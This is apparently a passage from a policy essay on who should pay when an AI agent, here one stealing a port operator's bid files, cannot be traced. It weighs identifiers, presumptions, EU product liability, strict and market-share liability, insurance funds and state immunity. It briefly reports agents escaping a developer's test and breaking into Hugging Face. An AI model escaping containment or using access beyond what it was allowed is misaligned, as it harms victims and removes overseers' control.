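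Open-weight models are harder to include, because people who run them on their own machines have no deployer to issue an identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest issuing identifiers through a free automatic service, like the one that gives websites their security certificates. Honest users might adopt it to keep access to services, but a thief would have no reason to.

The scheme could still help by making unidentified agents stand out. Suppose 1,000 honest agents and 10 hostile ones visit the port's website, and the hostile ones carry no credentials. If half of the honest agents have credentials, only 10 of the 510 unidentified visitors, or about 2%, are hostile. If 99% of the honest agents have credentials, 10 of the 20 unidentified visitors are hostile, and it becomes sensible to inspect them all. This works only when nearly all honest agents have credentials, and hostile agents with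 false credentials would reduce the benefit.

Near-universal adoption of identifiers would probably require a legal mandate, but that would burden every hobbyist who runs an agent at home. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited trials for now, in areas such as large payments and contacting people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services. Such trials seem the better starting point. They could sensibly also cover renting servers and buying access to powerful models, since most of the principals in the port case would need one or the other.

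Such a scheme is least likely to catch states. A government would probably exempt its own intelligence services, and it could issue genuine credentials to people who do not exist. The two Russian officers whom Britain accused of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury travelled on genuine Russian passports in false names.

If a country's registry vouched for hackers, companies elsewhere could stop trusting it. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government security certificate that would have let it read their encrypted web traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate. Cloud companies could likewise refuse agents from the registry. Honest firms in that country would lose business, which would give their government a reason to keep the registry trustworthy. This would do little to deter a ministry that runs its agents on its own machines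 and never shows a credential.

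## Who should pay when the principal stays hidden

In Version E of the port case, the port operator has lost its bid files and nobody has found out who ran the agent. Suppose investigators have identified only a rented server, the customer account that paid for it and perhaps the model. Lawmakers could still adopt one of several rules that would let the port operator recover its loss without proving who directed the agent.

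| Rule | Who pays | What the port operator must show | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption with a duty to disclose | The holder of the account, unless it clears itself | That the intruder used the account | Keeping logs and guarding keys |
| Strict liability for deployers | Whoever put the agent to work | Whose agent it was | More care, but also more effort to stay hidden |
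| Strict liability for developers | The company that built the model | Which model the agent used | Stronger safeguards and fewer open models |
| Shared liability | Every member of a group of suspects | That the culprit belongs to the group | Little extra care if the group is large |
| Compulsory insurance | The deployer's insurer | That the policy covers this agent | Care, if premiums reflect risk |
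| Compensation fund | A whole industry, through a levy | That an agent caused a loss the fund covers | Reporting losses |

### Multiplying the damages

Suppose a theft does 100 of harm and courts identify the responsible party one time in four. That party's expected liability is 0.25 × 100 = 25. A firm that could prevent the theft by spending 40 ought to do so, but it saves money by taking the chance. If courts award 400 when they identify the responsible party, expected liability rises to 0.25 × 400 = 100, and the firm saves money by preventing the theft. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) gives the general rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of liability.

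Courts seldom know the probability that a wrongdoer will be caught, and they limit how much they will add to compensation. In 2025 an American jury ordered the spyware maker NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. The American trade secrets statute is stricter, allowing at most three times the loss in total, which is too little if thieves escape more than two times in three.

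The calculation also fails when the defendant cannot pay or cannot be sued. A subsidiary with assets of 150 can lose at most 150, so its expected liability is 37.5. That is less than the 40 the precaution costs, so the subsidiary still won't take it. A state that no court can sue has an expected liability of zero, whatever the multiplier.

Higher damages also make hiding more valuable. If a firm can halve its chance of being caught by deleting its logs, doing so saves it four times as much on average when the award is 400 as when it is 100. Higher damages could also punish firms that come forward, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the multiplier is meant to make up for the chance of escape, and a firm that reports itself has given up that chance, so it should pay 100. The expected cost is then the same whether it confesses or hides, and even a small discount would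 make confessing cheaper.

One victim would receive 400 while three others received nothing. The extra 300 equals what those three lost, so there is a good case for paying it into a fund for victims whose attackers nobody finds.

### Making the account holder explain

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court draws from one proven fact unless the other side disproves it. Under a related rule in British traffic law, when a camera catches a speeding car, the registered keeper must say who was driving or face a penalty. A similar rule could require the holder of the account behind the port's intruder to hand over the account's records and say who was using it. If the holder refused, the court would presume that the agent was the holder's own.

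*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) proposes a presumption against developers. A victim would have to show that the agent departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practice. The developer would then be liable unless it proved that it had met the applicable standards or, where none existed, had maintained reasonable safeguards. This depends on having standards to judge the agent against, and the industry has few. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control, which would give courts a starting point.

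Someone could use the presumption to frame a rival. A competitor of the port operator could steal an innocent firm's key, run an agent through its account and leave that firm to clear itself. Suppose 100 accounts turn up in thefts like this, 70 belonging to culprits and 30 to innocent firms whose keys were stolen. If 25 of the innocent firms clear themselves and 5 of the culprits lie successfully, courts hold 65 guilty firms and 5 innocent ones liable, so about 7% of the firms held liable are innocent. If framing becomes more common and the number of innocent firms doubles to 60, with the same share clearing themselves, courts hold 10 innocent firms liable and the error rate rises to about 13%. The other 50 innocent firms still have to pay lawyers.

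A court can reduce the risk of framing by imposing only a duty to disclose when the account is the sole evidence against its holder. Framing someone is less attractive if it first prompts a search of login records that may identify whoever stole the key. The court could require a second fact, such as a payment or a use of the stolen files, before presuming that the account holder ran the agent. An honest firm that kept no records would still struggle to prove that it did nothing, so there is a case for letting it rely on the provider's logs.

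### What the Product Liability Directive covers

European Union law already has a version of this rule. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every care. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove.

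The explanatory recitals in the Council's version of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) apply this directly to AI. A claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. If a product cannot keep the logs that the law requires, the court presumes a defect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

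The directive covers AI systems whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. The manufacturer can be the company that built the agent, one that sells it under its own brand or, in some cases, one that built it for its own use. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

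None of this would help the port operator, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, and covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its copying. Purely economic loss, such as a lost contract, does not count on its own, even for consumers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

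If the agent had also wiped a port employee's own laptop and destroyed their family photographs, the directive would cover that loss, including the cost of recovering the files. The employee would still have to find out which product caused the loss and show that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. An agent that deletes files by mistake probably fails that test. It is less clear whether a thief's successful use of a model shows that the model is defective. But if the employee proved a defect, such as a missing safeguard, the thief's part in the harm would not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

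The directive also depends on national laws that many countries have been slow to pass. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three member states that had passed theirs by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. Finland and Sweden were proposing wording that might make the presumptions easier to trigger. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria still had no government bill in parliament on December 4. Until a state passes its law, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

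A second proposed European law would have done more for the port operator. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in ordinary negligence claims, including claims by companies, and let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems before a victim sued. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says several members think the recent incidents exposed gaps in the protection of European people and businesses.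 They have a point, because the fines regulators can impose on companies under the AI Act don't compensate the port operator.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the port operator would not have to prove carelessness. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the American rule for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Interface considers strict liability suitable when it is clear who should answer but hard to prove what they did wrong. That describes Version D, where a competing firm's agent left a test. In Version E the port operator doesn't know who should answer, so a strict rule for deployers gives it nobody to sue.

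Developers are easier to find, provided that investigators can identify the model. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) sets out the economic case for making AI providers pay, which is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, and users may be unable to recognise or correct a defect in an agent. Providers resist because they cannot predict what customers will do with their systems, and so cannot estimate the cost. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract once the law has settled who is liable. The port operator has no contract with either, so their agreement could determine who finally bears the cost but should not reduce the port operator's compensation.

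Developers have a stronger objection to paying when the harm is deliberate. A ministry might divide a theft into fifty requests that each look like routine network maintenance, and no filter would catch them without also blocking real engineers. One reply is that strict liability is meant for harm that people cannot prevent by being careful. If a model produces $1 billion of benefits and $20 million of damage, its developer can pay for the damage and still have a valuable product. A developer whose model does more damage than good would have a reason to withdraw it.

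A model's benefits go mostly to customers, and the developer may not be able to charge them enough to cover damages that depend on what spies decide to steal. We don't make crowbar manufacturers pay for burglaries. A fairer rule than strict liability would presume the developer liable for a break-in by its model unless it proves that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the theft. Full strict liability is much easier to justify for accidents in the developer's own tests, where the developer chose the risk and no outsider misused the model.

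Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports the concern that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Both seem likely, because a developer cannot supervise a model that strangers run on their own machines, and one that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do their work itself. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A company of OpenAI's size could afford such liability more easily than a small competitor.

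### When the culprit is one of several

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both men liable for the whole injury unless one could show that he had not caused it. The court reasoned that otherwise both would escape liability merely because more than one person had been careless.

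The port operator could use this rule if its records showed that two firms' stray agents had been on its server that night, but not which of them copied the files. Both firms would have been careless and would be in court. Yao observes that people debating AI often blame either the user or the developer for harm, although tort law has long had ways to hold several parties liable and let them divide the damages. In Version E, however, the suspects include every ministry and firm that might want the files, and most of them did nothing wrong.

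*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a larger group of possible defendants. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and nobody could tell which company had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

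By analogy, a developer with 20% of the market for AI agents would pay $600,000 of the port operator's $3 million loss. But models are not identical, and a company's share of sales may have little to do with its share of break-ins. The rule would also weaken developers' incentive to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 million would stop one such theft. A developer that had to pay for its own model's thefts would save $3 million by installing it. Under the market-share rule, it would save only $600,000, so it would leave the safeguard out.

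New York's highest court refused to extend market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not interchangeable and manufacturers sold them in different ways. The same reasoning applies to AI models, and a ministry using its own private model would not be in the market.

### Insurance and a fund for untraced agents

Britain requires drivers to carry insurance, and its rules for self-driving cars make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault. Interface suggests something similar for AI agents. This would solve the problem of the empty subsidiary, since the insurer could pay even if the deployer could not. But a ministry that wanted to stay hidden would not buy a policy, and a victim who could not identify a thief could not claim on the thief's policy.

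The port operator's own insurance might help, but it can become less reliable as the evidence against a state improves. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That exclusion would not apply to the theft of bid files, but it might apply to an attack that stopped the country's main port.

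British drivers also pay, through their premiums, for the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A fund for untraced agents could work the same way. Haykel describes an American precedent, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. The port operator would have to prove that there was an intrusion, that it suffered a loss and that an AI agent was responsible. If the ministry's role came to light five years later, the fund could pursue the ministry for the money.

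Suppose victims prove 1,000 such losses a year, averaging $200,000, and the fund pays 80% of each, or $160 million in total. If the companies that sell models and rent out servers have combined sales of $100 billion, a levy of 0.16% would cover it. These figures are invented, and few real ones exist. Haykel calls the lack of data on agents' accidents a major obstacle and suggests starting with narrow trials, such as one covering unauthorised payments by financial agents. The law is also unsettled. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question.

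A fund also invites false claims, because a company could wipe its own server and blame a stranger's agent. Britain's scheme for untraced drivers generally does not cover property damage alone, for much the same reason. A fund for agents could require independent forensic evidence and cover only part of a victim's loss.

The levy would make visible and mostly honest companies pay for a ministry's theft. That is unfair in the way careful drivers' premiums are unfair, but people accept those premiums because each driver pays little and the alternative is to leave the whole loss with the victim. The levy should still vary with risk, or a developer would gain nothing from better safeguards. Haykel also warns that the safest developers would leave a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising the others, so membership would have to be compulsory. The levy should depend on audited safeguards rather than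 the number of known incidents, because otherwise a company like Anthropic that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds would pay more than one that never looks.

A fund is probably the best rule for Version E, since it is the only one that pays without requiring the port operator to identify anyone. Its main weakness is that it does not deter the ministry. Also requiring account holders to disclose their records would at least give the fund some chance of recovering its money.

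### States that cannot be sued

If the evidence eventually leads to the ministry, the port operator will face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally cannot hear claims against another country over its governmental acts. The usual exceptions cover commercial dealings and some injuries that occur in the country where the victim sues.

An American living in Maryland sued Ethiopia for allegedly infecting his computer with spyware. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the exception to state immunity applied only if the whole wrong took place in the United States, and the spying had begun abroad. In 2022 an English judge let the satirist Ghanem al-Masarir sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones because he alleged personal injury. The British exception also covers damage to tangible property, but it does not cover the copying of bid files.

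The port operator could argue that stealing a competitor's bid is a commercial act, but courts usually look at the nature of an act rather than its purpose, and breaking into a server is not a form of trade. Even if the operator won, it could not seize most of the foreign state's property, such as its embassies and warships.

A private contractor has much less protection. NSO claimed immunity from WhatsApp's lawsuit because it had worked for foreign governments, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. A victim in Version C may therefore get more from the contractor than from the ministry that hired it, if the contractor can pay.

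### A rule made for falling satellites

The port operator's government can bring a claim against the ministry's state directly, but normally has to prove attribution and a breach. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 removes both requirements when a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. The launching state is then absolutely liable, however careful it was. The launching state is any state that launches the object, procures the launch or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, the victim's state can claim the full amount from any one of them. A claim for damage in space still requires proof of fault.

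In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up. Nobody disputed that the satellite was Soviet, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

The definition of a launching state would be very useful against proxies, because a state whose ministry "procured" an agent's operation through a contractor would be liable without any argument about effective control. In Version E, nobody can prove who procured the operation, but investigators know where the server was. If providing the territory were enough for liability, the host state would have to pay even if it had no warning.

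That would be a poor rule for AI agents. There are only a few hundred orbital launches a year, each visible for hundreds of kilometres, and a government can inspect a rocket before it leaves. But one person can start a thousand agents on a foreign server in an afternoon. Countries with large data centres would have to pay for damage done by hackers from around the world, and a ministry could make a rival country pay for the ministry's own thefts by renting servers in that country. A similar treaty also might not cover stolen information, because the convention covers only death, injury, ill health and damage to property.

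Absolute liability might work for the most capable models, which are rarer and easier to see than individual agents. Few companies train them, and those companies' governments know who they are. A treaty could make those governments absolutely liable for physical damage when a model escapes during testing, since the state that allowed the test is at least as easy to identify as one that allowed a space launch. The rule would have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face, if it had caused physical damage in another country. It would not cover Version E unless the agent came from such a test.

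Under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), by André Nollkaemper, Jean d'Aspremont and colleagues, when wrongful acts by more than one state contribute to a single, indivisible injury, each state would owe full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. If the ministry ordered the theft and the host state ignored a request to shut down the server, the port operator's government could claim the whole recoverable loss from the host state. The host state could then seek a contribution from the ministry's state.

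This would suit AI agents better than the space rule does, because a state would have to pay only if it had done something wrong, and a host state that knew nothing would not. However, it is a proposal by scholars that states have not adopted as a treaty. It also depends on identifying the states that share responsibility. If the ministry remains hidden, the port operator's government can pursue the host state only for the host's own failure to act, which the rule from the Corfu Channel case already allows.
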